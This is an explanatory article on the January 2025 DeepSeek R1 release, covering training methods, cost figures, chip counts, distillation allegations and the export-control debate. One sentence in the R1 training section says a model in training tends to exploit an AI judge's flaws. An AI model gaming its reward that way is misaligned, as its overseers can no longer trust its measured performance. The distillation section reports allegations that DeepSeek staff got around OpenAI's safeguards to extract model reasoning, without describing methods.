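# How the DeepSeek R1 release of January 2025 was interpreted

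## What DeepSeek released and how the news spread

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. On tests of mathematics, programming and science, R1 scored about as well as o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI, at roughly a twenty-seventh of the price. For a week, few people outside the field noticed. On Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free chatbot topped the download chart in Apple's US App Store, and the chip designer Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value. By the end of that week, politicians, investors and researchers had drawn contradictory conclusions about what R1 meant and what to expect or do next. Most of these interpretations rested on a few facts about the company, its models and the American rules on chips.

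### A hedge fund's AI laboratory

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, grew up in the southern province of Guangdong, entered Zhejiang University at 17 and finished a master's degree in engineering in 2010, according to the newspaper Business Recorder. In 2015 he co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which trades on mathematical models instead of human judgement. By the end of 2021 its portfolio exceeded 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion.

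A fund of this kind needs a lot of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Liang began buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021, according to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025). By mid-2022 High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100, the best AI chip then on the market, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites the Financial Times for those figures. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many chips.

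In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would put its resources into artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do most of the work people do. DeepSeek was founded a month later. In an interview that May, Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang said the new models got their own company because they had no direct connection with finance.

Liang gave a second interview in July 2024, and the translation, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, became the main English source on his aims. DeepSeek hired mostly recent graduates of Chinese universities, had no plans to raise outside money and published its models. Liang said that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He also estimated that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, twice as much because their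 model design and training were weaker and twice again because they used data less efficiently. People in China commonly said that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by one or two years, but Liang thought the gap that mattered was between originality and imitation.

DeepSeek already had some admirers in Silicon Valley by then, because its V2 model of May 2024 was cheap enough to set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. When the interviewer asked why V2 had surprised so many Americans, Liang said that the innovation was quite ordinary and that people were surprised because a Chinese company had made it. Much of the argument in January 2025 was about the same two points.

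### V3 and R1

DeepSeek (2024) announced V3, the model underneath R1, on 26 December 2024. V3 is a general-purpose chat model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted in training and store what a model has learned. It uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or a piece of one), which saves compute. Such savings are a form of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same quality for less compute.

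The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rated V3 as comparable to two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, based on the rental price of the Nvidia H800 chips used. This figure was public a month before the stock market reacted to it. Some specialists were impressed immediately. The programmer Willison wrote in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that the model "looks very significant" when DeepSeek had uploaded the files but not yet described them.

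R1 is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown what such models could do in September 2024 with a preview of o1. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure. DeepSeek's researchers started from the base version of V3, which had not been trained to chat, and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics with a single solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. The researchers then adjusted its parameters to make answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely and the rest less likely. They supplied no human-written solutions.

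The model's answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its own steps and try other approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers from this first version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The team therefore added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and several more rounds of training to produce R1.

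R1 is also an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its trained parameters and run them. DeepSeek (2025) released it under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification. The company invited users to distil R1, that is, to train weaker models on its outputs. DeepSeek had done this itself to produce six smaller models, which it published alongside R1.

People who used the chatbot first noticed that R1 displayed its reasoning as it worked. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary. It explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it wanted to keep the raw text for monitoring the model and had also weighed user experience and competitive advantage. An early version of R1 with visible steps had been online since November 2024, limited to 50 messages a day, as the newsletter article *Reasoning Revealed* described at the time.

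Companies that build products on a language model pay per million tokens, at a higher rate for the text the model returns than for the text they send it. The economist Taboga (2026) compared R1's rates with those of its American competitors in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. The table adds V3, at the price DeepSeek announced for February 2025.

| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
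|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 15.00 | 60.00 |

The full version of o1 cost the same as the preview, so it was about 27 times as expensive as R1 on both rates. The ordinary chat models were four to seven times as expensive as R1. Taboga points out that open weights also limited what anyone could charge for R1, since a competitor could rent chips and serve the same model.

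### American chip rules up to January 2025

US export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes them. Its October 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with each other. The rules stopped sales of the A100 and its successor, the H100.

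Nvidia complied with the letter of the rules by keeping the processing power and lowering the interconnect speed. The A100 needed no redesign. According to CSIS, Nvidia blew tiny fuses on finished chips and sold them as the A800. The H800, a modified H100, needed minor re-engineering. Chinese companies could buy both legally for about a year. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not correct the rules until October 2023.

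On 17 October 2023 the US government dropped the interconnect test and added a limit on "performance density", roughly processing power per unit of chip area, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). This ended legal sales to China of the H800, the chip DeepSeek reported using for V3. Nvidia then offered China the slower H20, which was still legal to sell there in January 2025. The H20 is less suited to training models but good at running them.

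The Biden administration added two more packages of export controls in its last weeks, both summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment, and added 140 Chinese entities to the list of buyers for whom suppliers need a licence. On 15 January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers to stop China from getting advanced chips or computing power through third countries. DeepSeek released R1 five days later. Neither package can have had much effect on a model that was already nearly finished.

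### 20 to 31 January 2025

DeepSeek published R1's weights, paper and prices on Monday 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. That day Liang also gave one of nine speeches at a closed-door symposium hosted by China's premier, Li Qiang. Business Recorder described television footage of a youthful man of 39 among grey-haired academics, officials and state-company heads. The invitation shows that Beijing rated DeepSeek highly before most of the West had heard of it. But the invitation is only weak evidence that the state directed the company, since the head of the search company Baidu had spoken at a similar meeting a year earlier. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, also thought it unlikely that the state had planned DeepSeek's rise.

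For the next few days, the release was discussed mostly by people who work with AI. Share prices had not yet fallen on Friday 24 January. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and according to Mok it also led the chart in 51 other countries. American technology shares fell the same day. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, and also a positive development because it might make it possible to get the same result for less money.

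Policy essays came next. Within days, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published one arguing, among other things, that AI companies put whatever they save on training into building smarter models. On 31 January Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, collected his colleagues' views in *DeepSeek* (2025). One of them, Rush Doshi, sorted the commentators into "downplayers", who suspected a hidden supply of advanced chips and still believed in export controls, and "hypers", who thought DeepSeek had innovated its way past the controls, evaded them, or both. Doshi thought it was too early to loosen the controls while so many facts were missing. Froman ended with a confident paragraph on how the United States should respond, then told readers that DeepSeek's model had written it.

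### Why the news broke a week late

The best measurements of the delay come from Bluesky, a social network. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked posts containing the company's name between 1 January and 1 March 2025 in seventeen communities, six with an interest in AI and eleven academic disciplines. After 20 January, activity rose slightly in the groups closest to AI practice, such as AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers, but stayed largely flat in groups further away until Monday 27 January. It then peaked around midday on 28 January in almost every group with enough data.

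The size of the jump also differed by group. Among users who followed nobody already discussing DeepSeek, the researchers estimated that the rate at which people started posting about it on 27 January was about 19 times the usual rate for AI researchers, 342 times for economists and 505 times for sociologists and anthropologists. The largest multiples mostly reflect a baseline close to zero, and only 2.7% of the sociologists and anthropologists ever posted on the subject, compared with 10.7% of the AI researchers. Bluesky's users are also not representative of the public. Still, the pattern fits two separate pieces of news, one that reached specialists in stages from December onwards and one that reached everybody else at once.

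Specialists knew R1 as the latest in a series, after V2, V3 and the November preview, and many of them presumably already thought it likely that a Chinese laboratory would soon come close to o1. Investors hearing the company's name for the first time had no such expectation.

V3's cost had been public since December and R1's price since 20 January, so a lack of published information can't explain the delay. Taboga, relying on market commentary, puts the share-price reaction between 24 and 27 January, after the first adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. Those dates span a weekend, so investors had to respond to several days of news in a single trading day. Companies were also reporting earnings at the time, so it is uncertain how much of the fall was due to DeepSeek. Plausibly, DeepSeek's own claims meant little to outsiders until somebody else had tested the model, while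 anyone could understand a place at the top of the App Store. Trump's inauguration may have drawn attention away from the release on the first day, but that is a guess.

Because of the delay, V3's cost, R1's abilities and the free app reached the general press together, and journalists often treated them as one event. Business Recorder, for instance, attributed the global sell-off to a free AI assistant that DeepSeek had launched the week before at a fraction of the usual cost.

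### The opposed readings

By 31 January people were drawing these conclusions from the release:

- Some took R1 as proof that export controls had failed, since a Chinese company had nearly caught up in spite of them, and others as proof that the controls were working, since Liang himself named the shortage of chips as his main problem.
- Some saw a technical breakthrough, while others saw an expected step in a long decline in costs, or hype, or even Chinese propaganda.
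- Some investors concluded that cheaper models would need fewer chips, and others that cheaper models would attract so much more use that demand for chips would grow.
- Some called R1 a "Sputnik moment" that obliged the United States to race harder, and others a reason to cooperate with China or to release more American models openly.

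## What the published figures measured and what stayed undisclosed

Several of these conclusions depended on the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3. DeepSeek had defined that figure narrowly, but many people who repeated it in January 2025 took it to mean the whole cost of building the model, which DeepSeek's papers do not give.

### The arithmetic behind $5.576 million

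DeepSeek counted the hours that its Nvidia H800 chips spent on the final version of V3 and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks the hours down by stage.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
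| Turning the base model into a chat model | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about 1,360 hours each, or 57 days, for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours. It measured the hours and calculated the dollar figure from an assumed rental rate. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres and did not rent the chips at that rate. At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million.

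DeepSeek stated in the same passage that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Sceptics mentioned in the newsletter article *How DeepSeek Did It* said it also omits salaries, data collection and labelling, and failed runs. The figure excludes the price of the hardware too. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, put 50,000 chips of the same generation at about $1 billion, which implies roughly $41 million for the 2,048 that trained V3.

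Outsiders can check some of this. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but as Amodei noted, nobody outside can verify how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on. A rough consistency check is still possible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Spread over 2,664,000 chip-hours, V3's reported training works out to about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip, roughly a sixth of the H800's peak speed in the 8-bit arithmetic that V3 mostly used. So DeepSeek did not need improbable efficiency to finish in the time it reported. This calculation can't show whether DeepSeek trained on more tokens than it reported.

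### Why V3 needed so few chip-hours

DeepSeek described its engineering in detail but did not say how much each part of it saved.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it leaves most of its parameters unused on any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token.

Without correction, the router in a mixture-of-experts model tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn very little. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which reduces quality somewhat. DeepSeek instead adjusts a small bias for each expert during training, raising it if the expert received too few tokens and lowering it if it received too many. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) point out in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that Google had already used mixture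 of experts for translation in 2020.

V3 also uses less memory to keep track of earlier text. A language model stores numbers for every token so far and reuses them to write the next one. In a long conversation, these numbers take up a large part of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version and expands it when needed. It takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*. An answer of 32,768 tokens therefore occupies about 2.3 gigabytes with V3's method and 17 with Llama's. The saving matters mostly when a model is writing, so it explains more of DeepSeek's low prices than of the $5.576 million training figure. It also helped in training R1, because reinforcement learning makes a model write millions of answers.

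DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but take half the memory and can be multiplied roughly twice as fast. Rounding errors can build up over a long calculation, so the team kept the running sums in higher precision. American laboratories had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

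Finally, DeepSeek had to work around the H800's reduced interconnect speed, which engineers with H100s would have had less reason to do. A slow interconnect hampers a mixture of experts more than an ordinary model, because the experts that a token needs may sit on different machines. DeepSeek's engineers restricted each token to experts on at most four machines and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing the traffic. They also wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which moves data while the chips are calculating so that they spend less time waiting.

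### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero learned by comparing its own answers, 16 to a problem. The researchers call the method group relative policy optimization, and it gives each answer a score called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training caps the size of each change and penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, which limits how far these scores can move it at once. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

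DeepSeek's method does not need the second model that proximal policy optimization, the standard alternative, uses to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. That model is usually about as large as the one being trained. In a comparison on a small model reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, proximal policy optimization came close to the same results after careful tuning, so the benefit of DeepSeek's method was mainly that it needed fewer computing resources.

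The training problems included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. The model earned rewards for correct results and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The researchers avoided using another AI model as judge on these problems, because a model in training tends to find and exploit a judge's flaws. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, each using 32 problems.

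Answer length and scores both jumped at step 8,200 of training, partly because the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. At about the same stage, the model began to write "wait", a word it had hardly used early in training, much more often before it reconsidered a step.

R1 itself went through four further stages, again starting from V3's base version. The table tracks accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness.

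| After this stage | AIME 2024, % | AlpacaEval 2.0, % |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| A few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Training on about 800,000 selected examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Second round of reinforcement learning (final R1) | 79.8 | 87.6 |

R1 was only slightly better at mathematics than R1-Zero but far more pleasant to use, partly because of a product decision. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or no pronoun at all. DeepSeek had people rewrite samples of its reasoning in a conversational style, had V3 produce more in the same style, and had people check the results, after which R1 mostly wrote "I". DeepSeek acknowledged that such writing could lead users to trust it more than they should, and said that the vivid style mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering and is not a sign of human-like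 intelligence.

### The price of the reinforcement learning

The January 2025 version of the R1 paper gave no compute figure for making R1 from V3. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left the figure out deliberately, and argued that publishing it would have shown that the company had more chips than it had suggested. Amodei guessed that this step "was probably very cheap".

DeepSeek published the compute figure for R1 in September 2025, when the journal Nature printed a peer-reviewed version of the paper. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 hours, preparing training examples took 5,000 and training R1 took another 41,000, for a total of 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. The work ran on 512 chips and used about 5% as many hours as V3. If the figure is right, Amodei guessed correctly, and Patel and colleagues misinterpreted DeepSeek's earlier silence about it. DeepSeek also disclosed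 in the new version that it had run preparatory experiments on A100s with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, so it still had a reason to be quiet about some of its chips. It did not say how many A100s it used or for how long.

The $294,000 figure excludes the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on. Adding the costs of the final training runs for both models gives $5.87 million, which still excludes the cost of the research behind them.

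### How "final run" became "what it cost to build"

The change of meaning started with V3. On 26 December 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had trained its model on "a joke of a budget" of 2,048 chips for two months and $6 million. Maginative's *DeepSeek-V3 achieves frontier AI performance at a fraction of the cost* reproduced the post. Karpathy was describing a training run, which was clear enough to specialists, who know that the final run is a small part of what a laboratory spends.

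Outside that circle, people soon dropped the qualification. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned that "the cited numbers are not yet true", then added a correction saying that its criticism applied to the public reaction, because DeepSeek had stated the limits of its figure. Bank of America analysts made the same mistake in January when, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, they called DeepSeek's claim "misleading" for omitting research costs, although DeepSeek had said that it omitted them. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* presented an estimate of $1.6 billion in hardware as undermining a supposed company claim that DeepSeek "only cost $6 million". The two figures are compatible, since the $6 million is the rental value of a two-month run and the $1.6 billion is an estimate for all the hardware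 the company had bought.

Comparisons with American models had a similar problem. Mercer and colleagues repeated a claim that V3 had cost one-fiftieth as much as comparable models, but better-documented estimates imply a smaller gap. Taboga compares V3's $5.576 million with the compute costs of three American models, taken from Stanford's AI Index.

| Model | Estimated compute cost | Multiple of V3's |
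|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4 | $79 million | 14 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | $170 million | 30 |
| Google Gemini 1.0 Ultra | $192 million | 34 |

Even these ratios compare DeepSeek's own figure with outsiders' estimates, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra date from 2023. Amodei, who runs a rival company, gave no exact number but wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closer competitor, had cost "a few $10M's", which would make the ratio smaller still.

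People also quoted a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* pointed out that Altman had not explained what he was counting. Renting 30,000 chips at $3 an hour each for 50 days would cost $108 million, so he may have meant the final run alone, but he may equally have meant everything, including experiments and data. The popular claim that DeepSeek's figure was 5% of GPT-4's is a fair comparison only if he meant the final run.

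Some coverage also took the September 2025 figure out of context, though on a smaller scale. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reprinted from Nature, said that the $294,000 came on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* gave only the smaller number in its headline. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* opened by comparing it with Amodei's projection that a single model might one day cost $100 billion. That sets the cost of the last step in making one model against the whole cost of a future one.

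### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek's papers report that V3 was trained on 2,048 H800 GPUs and R1 on 512, which may have been among the 2,048. They also mention A100s without saying how many. They give no total GPU count, which allowed a rumour about the number to circulate in January 2025.

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI laboratories, told CNBC he believed DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it could not talk about because of the export controls. If so, DeepSeek's main fleet consisted of chips that American rules had barred from China from the start. He offered no evidence. The German technology site heise suggested a misunderstanding, since the H100, H800 and H20 all belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation and the reported total of 50,000 covered all three.

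The mixed count came from SemiAnalysis. On 31 January, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100". They estimated that it had about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, with orders for many more H20s. By their estimates, up to 30,000 of the 50,000 were H20s, and DeepSeek had not necessarily received all of them. They added that DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent, High-Flyer, and that the two used them in several places for trading, serving customers, research and training. Heise's total was 60,000, presumably because it added the 10,000 older A100s.

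Amodei had also spoken of "50,000 H100's" in interviews. In his essay of 29 January he called this "a subtly incorrect summary of the reporting" and replaced it with the mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. He thought the correction didn't change the situation much, which is fair for an estimate of DeepSeek's total compute. But it matters a great deal for legality, because the H800s were legal until October 2023 and the H20s were still legal, so only the 10,000 H100s would be suspect. Amodei wrote that any H100s must have been smuggled. Patel and colleagues wrote only that DeepSeek had "access to" its chips, which could also include some rented outside China.

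Nvidia called DeepSeek's advances "fully export control compliant" in a statement quoted by Amodei. This statement and the H100 estimate could both be true, though people often treat them as contradictory. Nvidia was describing the work DeepSeek had published, and V3 and R1 could both have run on legally bought H800s while DeepSeek had H100s elsewhere in its fleet. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in saying that its customers followed the rules. No public inventory of DeepSeek's chips settles the matter.

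### What DeepSeek spent in total

Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending come from multiplying a disputed number of chips by a typical price, not from company accounts. Patel and colleagues put its servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them, and said they were confident that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Amodei estimated that the 50,000 chips cost about $1 billion. High-Flyer also used some of the machines for trading.

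V3's final run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the estimated 50,000 Hopper chips, leaving the rest available for other work. Patel and colleagues wrote that the compressed attention method alone took a team several months to develop. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen of CSIS saw some merit in the argument that the controls had failed to restrain China, but said it was wrong to conclude from DeepSeek's efficiency that companies can develop and run strong models without huge numbers of advanced chips.

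### Where the training data came from

The V3 report gives the amount of training text, 14.8 trillion tokens, but few other details about it. DeepSeek added some in a later version of the R1 paper, in response to referees. According to that version, the base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, and the team added no AI-generated text. Some of the web pages, however, contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so V3 may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek denied adding such answers on purpose in the last phase of pre-training.

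The data remain unpublished. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the paper, said of its methods that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Others can now check and improve those methods. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay by a researcher in AI governance, challenges the paper's claims about cost and calls for compulsory documentation of training data and for independent audits.

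### The distillation allegations

DeepSeek invites others to distil R1, but OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models. The accusation that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs this way appeared within days of the stock market fall.

On 29 January 2025 OpenAI said that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence", but neither he nor OpenAI published any. Mercer and colleagues noted a few days later that no further analysis or confirmation had followed. Patel and colleagues also wrote that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, without showing how they knew. Amodei declined to take a position and took DeepSeek at its word.

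The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in an April 2025 report, judging it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. It relied mainly on a statement from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, and had used those models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. The statement is much more specific than the January accusation, but it comes from a competitor, and the committee did not publish account records or samples that would let others check it. The committee also wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. That description would fit H800s bought lawfully before October 2023, so it doesn't settle the question about the H100s either.

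DeepSeek gave its fullest answer with the Nature paper, when its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The published method for R1-Zero is consistent with this, since its training used no example solutions. The later stages of R1's training used about 800,000 examples, most of which DeepSeek says came from its own models. The paper names V3 as the judge of training answers, and it also discloses that the team used an OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, to score two standard benchmarks. DeepSeek would therefore be expected to send OpenAI some grading requests, but benchmark scoring would not explain the filtering and transforming of data that OpenAI alleged.

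Independent replications are the best evidence on DeepSeek's side. On 25 January 2025 a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology applied reinforcement learning to a small Qwen model, using 8,000 mathematics problems and no worked solutions. The model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, and it too began to write longer answers and check its own work. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that he could not be 100% sure R1 had used no OpenAI examples, but he thought the replications showed that such examples weren't needed to explain its results. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

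The replications show that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of reasoning in a good base model, but they don't explain what made R1's base model, V3, good. Mercer and colleagues reported that researchers who had tried similar methods two years earlier got much worse results, usually attributed to weaker base models. DeepSeek wrote that V3's training data contained a great deal of worked reasoning in mathematics and code, and it admits that some of the web pages in that data came from OpenAI's models. If American models helped R1, they probably helped mostly through V3, and nobody outside the company can measure how much.

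In February 2026, Anthropic separately accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, and said that some had made Claude write out reasoning step by step or grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. Anthropic described how it had linked the accounts to the companies, partly through request metadata, but did not release the underlying records.

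DeepSeek's share was 150,000 exchanges, under 1% of the total. Even at 5,000 tokens each, they would amount to about 0.005% of V3's pre-training text. The later stages of training use far less data, and 150,000 would be a substantial number compared with R1's 800,000 examples. But the accusation came thirteen months after R1's release and is weak evidence about how DeepSeek made that model. DeepSeek's answers to the Nature referees came five months before the accusation and concerned OpenAI's models.

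### What was public then and now

| Matter | End of January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final run | 2,788,000 H800 hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour | The same figures, still from DeepSeek alone |
| R1's training on top of V3 | No figure | 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000, without the A100 experiments |
| Research, failed runs and staff | Left out, and DeepSeek said so for research and trial runs | No figure in either paper |
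| Total chips | Wang: 50,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues: about 50,000 Hopper chips, of which about 10,000 H100s | DeepSeek's papers confirm H800s and A100s but give no total |
| Compliance with export controls | Nvidia said DeepSeek complied; Amodei thought any H100s must have been smuggled | No public inventory to settle it |
| Total spending | Estimates from over $500 million to $1.6 billion for hardware | No figure in either paper |
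| Source of V3's training data | Hardly described | Web pages and e-books, some with OpenAI-generated answers; data unpublished |
| Use of OpenAI's outputs | OpenAI suspected it and showed no evidence | OpenAI made specific allegations to the House committee; DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples; replications show R1 did not need them |
| Use of Claude's outputs | No public allegation | Anthropic alleged over 150,000 exchanges and released no records |

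## Export controls: failed, or working

Most people on both sides of the argument about export controls agreed that DeepSeek had trained models close to the best American ones on H800s, chips that the October 2022 rules had allowed. They disagreed about whether the controls had failed or were working because the first group judged them by the models and the second by the chips.

### The case that the controls had failed

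John Villasenor's *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025), published two days after the stock market fall, argued that if DeepSeek's cost figures proved accurate, the controls might be speeding up the progress that officials wanted to slow. American companies, he wrote, assume that more computing power is always better, and because they can buy so much of it, they feel little pressure to use it carefully. Chinese engineers cannot keep adding more of the best chips, so they have to look for methods that need fewer. DeepSeek had found some, and Villasenor was sure that other Chinese companies were looking too.

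Villasenor also criticized the controls for reasons that did not depend on R1. Smugglers ran a black market in restricted chips, Chinese companies could rent time on chips in other countries, and the rules cost American firms foreign sales. He expected that China would "inevitably" make its own leading-edge chips, and that it would then have both the hardware and the efficient methods. He recommended staying ahead of China through investment at home and light regulation.

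Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the news agency AFP that the limits on chips had forced DeepSeek to train more efficiently, and that the controls were "ineffective at preventing other countries from developing frontier models" (*DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' reveals holes in US chip controls*, Daily Sabah, 2025). He thought history showed that nobody can contain a general-purpose technology.

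Yasir Atalan wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that R1 had come "contrary to what export controls promised", and noted that three other Chinese laboratories had announced models around the same time that they said could match o1. But he expected tighter controls to limit how many people Chinese companies could serve, since answering users' questions still takes a lot of compute. He wanted narrower rules and better enforcement instead of blanket restrictions.

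In November 2024, before R1's release, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that efficiency gains had already eroded the advantage that export controls were supposed to protect. They described how the Chinese technology company Tencent ran its Hunyuan-Large model on H20 chips, which were legal to buy. R1 gave people who already held this view a much more famous example.

### The case that the controls were working

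Amodei published his essay on the same day as Villasenor and started from DeepSeek's reported fleet of 50,000 chips, a mixture of H800s from before the ban, still-legal H20s and probably smuggled H100s. He reasoned that if the rules had no effect, the fleet would have been entirely H100s. He took the mixture as evidence that officials were closing gaps as they found them.

Amodei also argued that 50,000 chips was too small a number to judge the policy by. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He thought a company could hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips would be physically hard to smuggle. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. He called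 this a "unipolar" world, and thought the lead might last because AI can help build better AI.

Gregory Allen's March 2025 paper for CSIS cites reporting on eight smuggling networks, each of which showed journalists evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Those deals total at least $800 million, about the amount Amodei thought a buyer could conceal, though nobody knows how many networks the journalists missed.

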